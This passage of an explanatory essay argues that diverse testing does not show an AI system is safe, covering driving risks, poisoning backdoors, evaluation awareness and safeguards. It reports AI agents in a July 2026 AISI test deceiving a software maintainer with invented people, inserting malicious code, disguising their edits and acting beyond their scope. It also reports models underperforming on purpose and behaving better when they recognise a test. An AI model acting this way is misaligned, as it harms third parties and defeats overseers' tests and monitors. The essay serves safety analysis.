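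With a finer division of a second set of sensor data, about 95% of use fell in conditions with fewer than five examples. The figure for 275 hospital admissions was also about 95%, which the paper presents as evidence of a general pattern, but a different division could have given a different figure. The published results also estimate each condition's probability from its observed frequency instead of with the Good–Turing formula. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, observed frequencies assign all the probability to things already seen, so the 95% covers conditions with one to four examples and includes nothing for conditions with none.

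The estimate is easier to apply in software testing, where a program called a *fuzzer* generates test inputs automatically. Testers treat types of program behaviour as species and estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. The first error would be a new type of behaviour, so if the fuzzer has found no errors, this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018). The bound covers only inputs from that fuzzer, so it doesn't apply to real users, and the success rate of automated red-teaming has the same limit.

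### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Koopman argues that driving a car a long way and fixing every problem it meets can fail to make it safe if dangerous surprises have a *heavy tail*. This means that there are a huge number of kinds of surprise, each very rare, but together common enough to matter.

He imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Both drive a billion test miles, and the engineers fix every kind of surprise they see. The first five rows of the table follow his figures, and the last row applies the Good–Turing estimate to them.

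| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |
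| Chance that the next surprise in testing is of a new kind | Almost 0% | About 99% |

In the second case, engineers fix about 1,000 problems and the car is only 1% safer. The two cars have the same number of surprises per mile, but the engineers can tell them apart by checking how often the same kind of surprise recurs. If nearly every surprise is the first of its kind, fixing them one by one won't help much.

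Repeating the same tests doesn't solve the problem of unidentified risks. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox": once engineers have fixed a system until it passes a set of simulations, it is free only of the bugs those simulations can find.

Familiar objects can also cause surprises. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a pedestrian resting a hand on a stop sign's pole and a construction worker holding a similar sign. The car may go once the pedestrian has crossed, but it has to wait for the worker to turn the sign to "slow". Any good dataset will contain people, poles and stop signs, but the team may still never have considered this combination.

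One weakness in the argument is its assumption that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Koopman's own team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. Adding images of those scenes might help the system with raincoats, high-visibility jackets and other bright clothes at once. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of the argument, accepts that engineers can generalise from road data to whole classes of unusual situations. But he also warns that retraining may not fix even a known problem, and cites a March 2026 *Wired* report on a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

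Another reply is that a car doesn't have to handle every surprise, only enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. Koopman agrees, though he thinks robotaxis are at least a decade away from this, if they can reach it at all. The figures in the table are illustrations, and neither they nor his estimate establish how heavy the tail is on real roads. One of his 2018 slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

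A car could also stay safe by recognising that something is unfamiliar and getting help. Robotaxi companies already employ remote assistants for this. The car has to request help in time, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and avoid mistakes. Koopman considers getting the car to request help in time a huge technical challenge, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A crude detector of unfamiliar images can even add danger, as in SMIRK, where one made the braking system miss far more construction workers.

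### Can the data define the operating conditions?

If experts leave conditions off the list, a team could try to derive the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data instead. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a way to do this. Each recorded condition is a point, such as a particular combination of altitude and speed. The method gives every point $x_i$ a smooth bump, $\alpha_i$, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away, then combines them:

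$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

A condition $x$ counts as inside the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ is above a threshold. Engineers choose in advance what share of valid conditions they will accept excluding by mistake, then use separate records to set the threshold. They can also mark points as outside the ODD, and the method shrinks nearby bumps until those points score close to zero.

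The researchers tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODDs they already knew. They had 622,110 recorded points for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD were actually inside it. But with a target of excluding 10% of valid conditions, the method recognised only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. Christensen and colleagues explain that the recordings did not cover large parts of the known domain. The 10% target held for conditions resembling the recordings, but many of the test conditions came from elsewhere in the ODD.

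So the method can't recover valid conditions that are far from anything recorded. If the team also has an expert's ODD, comparing the two can help find these conditions, since the parts that only the expert's version includes are places to collect more data. Without that comparison, the team can't tell whether a condition is missing because it is impossible, because it is dangerous, or because nobody went there. A missing dimension is even harder to find. If nobody recorded whether the traffic lights were working, the team can't learn from the data that it matters.

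The method also doesn't establish that the recorded conditions are safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that an unsafe condition in the recordings stays inside the ODD unless somebody marks it as outside. They intend the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside expert knowledge.

Using such an ODD to judge the same dataset would be circular, because a dataset will always cover most of a domain drawn around its own points. The same circularity can arise less formally. Heyn and colleagues list "design domain depends on available data" among the challenges they found in interviews with practitioners. A team that has no images of fog might exclude fog from the ODD, which raises the coverage score even if the car still drives itself in fog.

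A data-derived ODD is more useful while the system is running. The score falls gradually as conditions move away from the recorded ones, so a drop could trigger a warning to an operator or a switch to a more cautious mode. It would only detect changes in the properties it measures.

### Learning from failures in use

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the period after customers start using a system. The clause covers what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve new problems. A team can learn from incident reports in this period that its list of risks was incomplete.

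Suppose a car brakes late for a child in a yellow raincoat, and the child is unhurt. Koopman argues that a dangerous event is a safety problem even if nobody is harmed, and that companies should act the first time they see one. The classifier's team might start by adding images of yellow raincoats, but it should also check whether the problem extends to other bright clothing, to children or to wet roads. It then writes a data requirement for the condition it finds responsible. Adding that condition to the list may lower the coverage score, as snow did for the road signs, even though the data are no worse than before.

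The cause of a failure isn't always clear. One practitioner interviewed by Heyn and colleagues said a supplier's model was a black box, so his team couldn't tell whether an error came from classification, planning or execution. A team in that position may collect new images for a problem that images can't fix. Runtime monitors can collect examples automatically, but without a measure of variety, engineers struggle to decide which ones they need.

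Many failures also go unreported. A classifier that misses a pedestrian on the pavement doesn't record the miss, and nobody complains because the car was never going to hit her. A second sensor, a sudden intervention by the driver or a human review of random footage could reveal it. The chatbot's maker has a harder problem, because a user who wanted a poison recipe has good reason not to report getting one. Its team therefore has to review a random sample of conversations as well as the complaints, and some reviewers should look for harms that aren't yet in the taxonomy.

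## Can an unsafe system pass a diverse test?

Yes. A system can have a fault that shows up only outside the conditions a test varied, and a language model may behave better in a test than in use. These problems remain even if the team has listed every risk it can think of and run enough tests for each. To conclude from a good result on a diverse test that a system will behave safely in use, the team has to assume that:

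- inputs in use will be like the test inputs;
- the system will treat similar inputs in a similar way;
- its developers did not fit it to the test;
- it behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it;
- its safe answers show that it avoids harm, and not just that it lacks the ability to cause it;
- its surroundings in use will be like those in the test.

Diversity mainly supports the first assumption. The others need evidence of their own.

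### Same training, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. These models may behave differently elsewhere, and nothing in the process selects the one that behaves best.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. They then tested the copies on ordinary and altered images.

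| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The fall in average accuracy is unsurprising, since the altered images differ from the training data. The new problem is the spread between the copies' scores, which was 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones.

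The same thing happened with a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. A test set covering only the four familiar cameras would not have shown this difference. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample didn't explain all the extra variation between copies.

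These models are old and small by current standards. A larger image classifier, trained on far more data, was more accurate but still showed the effect. On images with altered contrast, its copies varied by 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

A diverse test works well when somebody knows which condition to vary. For example, a test with pixelated images would reveal which copies handle them badly. But the result applies only to the copy tested. If the team retrains the road-scene classifier, even on the same images, it produces a new model and should run the whole test again. The team could also train several copies and look for images on which they disagree. In the ResNet-50 experiment, pairs of copies gave different answers on 25% of ordinary images and on 51% of images that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

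### Failures that need a trigger

A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can create one by *poisoning* the training data, which means planting examples that teach the model to respond to the trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, while 100 were not. The backdoored models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

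Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor more dangerous than gibberish. They fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Without the trigger, the model still refused them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

A diverse test is very unlikely to contain the trigger. If the trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a program that tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all. The fine-tuned model also rarely responded to phrases that resembled the trigger. Testers who choose prompts by their distance from one another assume that similar prompts tend to fail together, which is wrong here.

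Measuring the diversity of the training data doesn't help much more. A few hundred strange documents would barely change the diversity score of a huge dataset, and might raise it. Collecting data from more sources could increase the danger, since it gives attackers more places to plant documents. A record of where each document came from is more useful, because the team can then check the sources that outsiders can edit.

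The experiments don't establish that a dangerous backdoor would survive the full training of a commercial model. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Some isolated failures occur without an attacker. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues imagine a neural network that predicts a car's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and rainfall. Tests at evenly spaced values find it safe at all but three separate points. Developers can then test more densely around those points, but with wider spacing they might have missed all three. For a small network with a few numerical inputs, they may be able to use *formal verification*, which mathematically proves that a property holds for every input in a range. Nobody can define the range of things people might type into a chatbot that precisely.

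### Attackers and leaked tests

A random test estimates how often a system fails, but an attacker looks for a single failure and then repeats it. Suppose a chatbot refuses to give a poison recipe under 999 pretexts and gives one under the thousandth. If all the pretexts are equally common in a test, the chatbot will score about 99.9%. An attacker who finds the thousandth pretext will succeed every time and can post it online for others to use. Varying the pretexts in testing gives the chatbot's developers a better chance of finding that one first. For this risk, they should report their worst result and how hard the red-teamers tried, rather than the average score.

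Developers can also fit a system to the test. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a team can add any single test case to the training data and find a model that passes it, without fixing the wider kind of failure the case represents. They therefore require a log of the steps taken to hide the verification data from developers. For critical systems, they suggest that one team or organisation may need to do the development and another the verification.

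Test data is harder to hide from language models, because their makers train them on text from the public web. A test published there may end up in the next model's training data. Diversity doesn't prevent this, because 1,000 varied prompts can leak as easily as 1,000 copies of one prompt. A team can check for leaks by writing new prompts in the same categories and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets. A much lower score on the new prompts suggests that the model had learned the old ones, unless the new prompts are harder.

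### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. Only acting on it makes a test result misleading, but the other two are easier to measure.

Studies have found that models refuse more often, and earn higher safety scores, when they mention that they may be in a test. Recognising the test may not cause this, since an openly harmful request is both easy to refuse and easy to recognise as a test. Stronger evidence of a causal effect comes from experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being in a test changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

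In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal representations of six open models with the text they produce. They used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research, each pair differing only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator. They averaged the differences in each model's internal activity between the paired prompts to build a *probe*, a simple formula that scores how test-like a prompt appears to the model. They then applied the probe to real conversations and to prompts from MASK, a public test of honesty. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time in every model, at the layer where it worked best.

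The models rarely mentioned being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the MASK prompts showed no sign of test awareness, and at most 0.2% showed a clear sign. A prompt's probe score also poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test. A team that searches a chatbot's answers for mentions of being tested may therefore find almost none, even though the model can distinguish tests from real use.

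The probe may have detected something simpler than awareness, because the MASK prompts also differed from the conversations in topic, style and length. Researchers disagree about how much awareness changes behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite one 2026 paper in which models scored safer when they knew how evaluations are designed, and another in which awareness had only a limited effect. If the first result is right, even a leaked description of a test could raise a model's score without making the model safer in use.

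Developers of commercial models report the same problem, though they measure it in different ways:

- Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than the model before it. But the blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. He predicts that later models will get better at this and mention it less.
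- For Claude Mythos Preview, hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, gives a figure of about 29%. This is the share of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was considering whether it was in a test.
- In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". In Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found significantly more spoken awareness than in earlier models.
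- OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Making prompts more diverse doesn't help if they all look like tests. The table uses invented figures for a chatbot that behaves better whenever it recognises a test.

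| | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that the chatbot takes for a test | 80% | 5% |
| Failure rate on those prompts | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate on all other prompts | 10% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate | 2.8% | 9.55% |

Doubling the number of harms and languages in the test would leave the result at 2.8% as long as the chatbot still recognised 80% of the prompts as tests. The team also needs to vary how closely the prompts resemble a test. For example, some could be bare requests for a recipe, while others come at the end of a long, untidy conversation about something else.

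Real conversations are the obvious source of realistic prompts. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But severe harms are rare in real conversations, so testers have to invent scenarios for them, and these can be the easiest for a model to recognise as tests. Tests may therefore be least realistic for the most severe harms. Mythos Preview's clearest remarks about tests came mainly in extreme scenarios, such as one in which testers told it that a misaligned AI had stolen it.

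### Safe, or just unable?

A chatbot that knows no chemistry will pass every test about poison recipes. Passing is evidence that this chatbot is safe, but that evidence no longer holds once the maker improves the model or connects it to a search engine. The safety case should therefore state whether the chatbot passes because it refuses to help or because it doesn't know how.

Trying to make a model safer can also make it less capable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a fine-tuned model to preserve its refusals. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on school maths problems.

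| Version | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

Someone who saw only the last column would choose the safest version and might not notice its 19-point loss of accuracy. The most accurate version lost less than one point and still achieved most of the same reduction in harmful answers, so most of the improvement didn't require a large loss of accuracy. With one of the Qwen models, SafeLoRA improved both figures.

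A model that loses ability doesn't always look safer. In the training study described earlier, the judge often labelled meaningless one-letter answers unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside any safety score. For the chatbot, the team could also ask harmless chemistry questions of similar difficulty. If it can't answer those, its failure to answer questions about poison is weak evidence that it would refuse if it were able to answer.

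Even an ability test can mislead if the model deliberately underperforms. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, adversarial testing showed that Astra could do this and evade monitors built to detect it.

### Varied prompts in one environment

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. It reacts to web pages, error messages and other agents as well as to its instructions. A test that runs 1,000 different tasks on the same sealed computer has diverse instructions but not diverse surroundings.

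The surroundings can matter a lot, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on hacking challenges in two simulated networks. To measure what the models could do, AISI gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

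In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are not reliable failure rates, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

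AISI's explanation suggests several dimensions that a more varied test could include.

| Dimension | In these runs | What a varied test could add |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open | None, or approved sites only |
| Whether the task seems solvable within its limits | In some runs, a faulty prompt suggested that it was not | Tasks of both kinds, labelled as such |
| Limits in the instructions | No specific ban on deceiving people | An explicit ban |
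| Other agents | Able to leave one another messages | No contact |
| Developers' filters | Off | On |

Three levels of internet access and two of everything else give 48 combinations for a single task. Rewording the task wouldn't cover any of the missing combinations. The faulty prompt doesn't explain every case either, since some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

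AISI doesn't know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. If they did, the behaviour may be less likely in ordinary use. The report also shows that realism and safety conflict in such tests. An agent on a sealed computer has no real people to deceive and may recognise a test more easily, but a test with live internet access can hurt someone. AISI is now adding finer network controls to try to keep most of the realism.

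A model that passes a test in one environment may still fail in another. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. But Futurum Group reports that in AISI's tests, Astra took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when it was given an explicit scope.

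### What the rest of the safety case adds

Engineers who use diverse tests can accept all of these objections, because no serious assurance method relies on data alone. AMLAS claims only that good data make a safe model possible. It has separate stages for building the model, verifying it and putting it into the wider system, and it allows a team to prove less about the model if a conventional component provides a backup. For example, a car might have a radar that brakes for any solid object, whether or not the classifier recognises it as a pedestrian. Tests of the classifier then don't have to find every fault, provided the radar stops the remaining ones from hurting anyone.

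This reply is largely convincing for the road-scene classifier. The classifier can't recognise a test or deliberately underperform, and most of its faults probably come from ordinary gaps in the data, which diverse tests are good at finding. Those tests also improve the other safeguards. For example, if the classifier fails in fog during testing, the team can exclude fog from the operational design domain and build a monitor that detects it. For chatbots and agents, safety depends more on the other safeguards, each of which has gaps.

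*Monitoring* can catch behaviour that no test included. AISI discovered its incident because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. OpenAI is broadly deploying monitors for misaligned behaviour. One way to monitor a model is to read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this is getting harder. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought substantially less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

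*Containment* limits the damage from a fault that nobody has found. In AISI's tests, isolation kept the agents away from AISI's other internal systems, although none tried to break out. It didn't protect people on the internet, because AISI had deliberately left internet access open. Human caution stopped the worst attempts, though AISI admits that it sometimes did so only narrowly. A person who checks hundreds of harmless code changes a day may eventually approve a bad one. Containment offers little protection with the chatbot, because its harmful output is the text it sends to the user.

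*Inspection of a model's internals* can reveal things its answers don't. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 indicates that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, it is aware that they are transgressive. A tester who saw only the actions might have taken them for honest mistakes. But a probe finds only what somebody built it to find, and it may not work everywhere in a model. In one of the six models Heidari and colleagues studied, their main probe worked only in the earliest layers and did little better than guessing in the rest. There is also little reason to expect a probe to find a backdoor while the trigger is absent.

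*Staged release* means giving a system to a few users first and adding more if nothing goes wrong. The evidence comes from real use, so the team doesn't have to make test prompts look realistic. Any fault also reaches fewer people. But the early users may be unusually careful or well-intentioned. A company that tries the chatbot on its own staff will learn little about how strangers will attack it, and an attacker who has planted a backdoor can wait for the full release before using it.

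Combining the safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a system has 1,000 dangerous faults, and testing, monitoring and containment each miss 10% of them. If the misses are independent, an average of one fault gets past all three. But if every safeguard misses the same 100 faults, all 100 get through. This could happen with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises any kind of oversight, because it might pass the test and also avoid triggering the monitor. A team that relies on several safeguards therefore needs evidence that they don't share a weakness. It could get this by planting known faults in a copy of the system and recording which safeguards catch each one.
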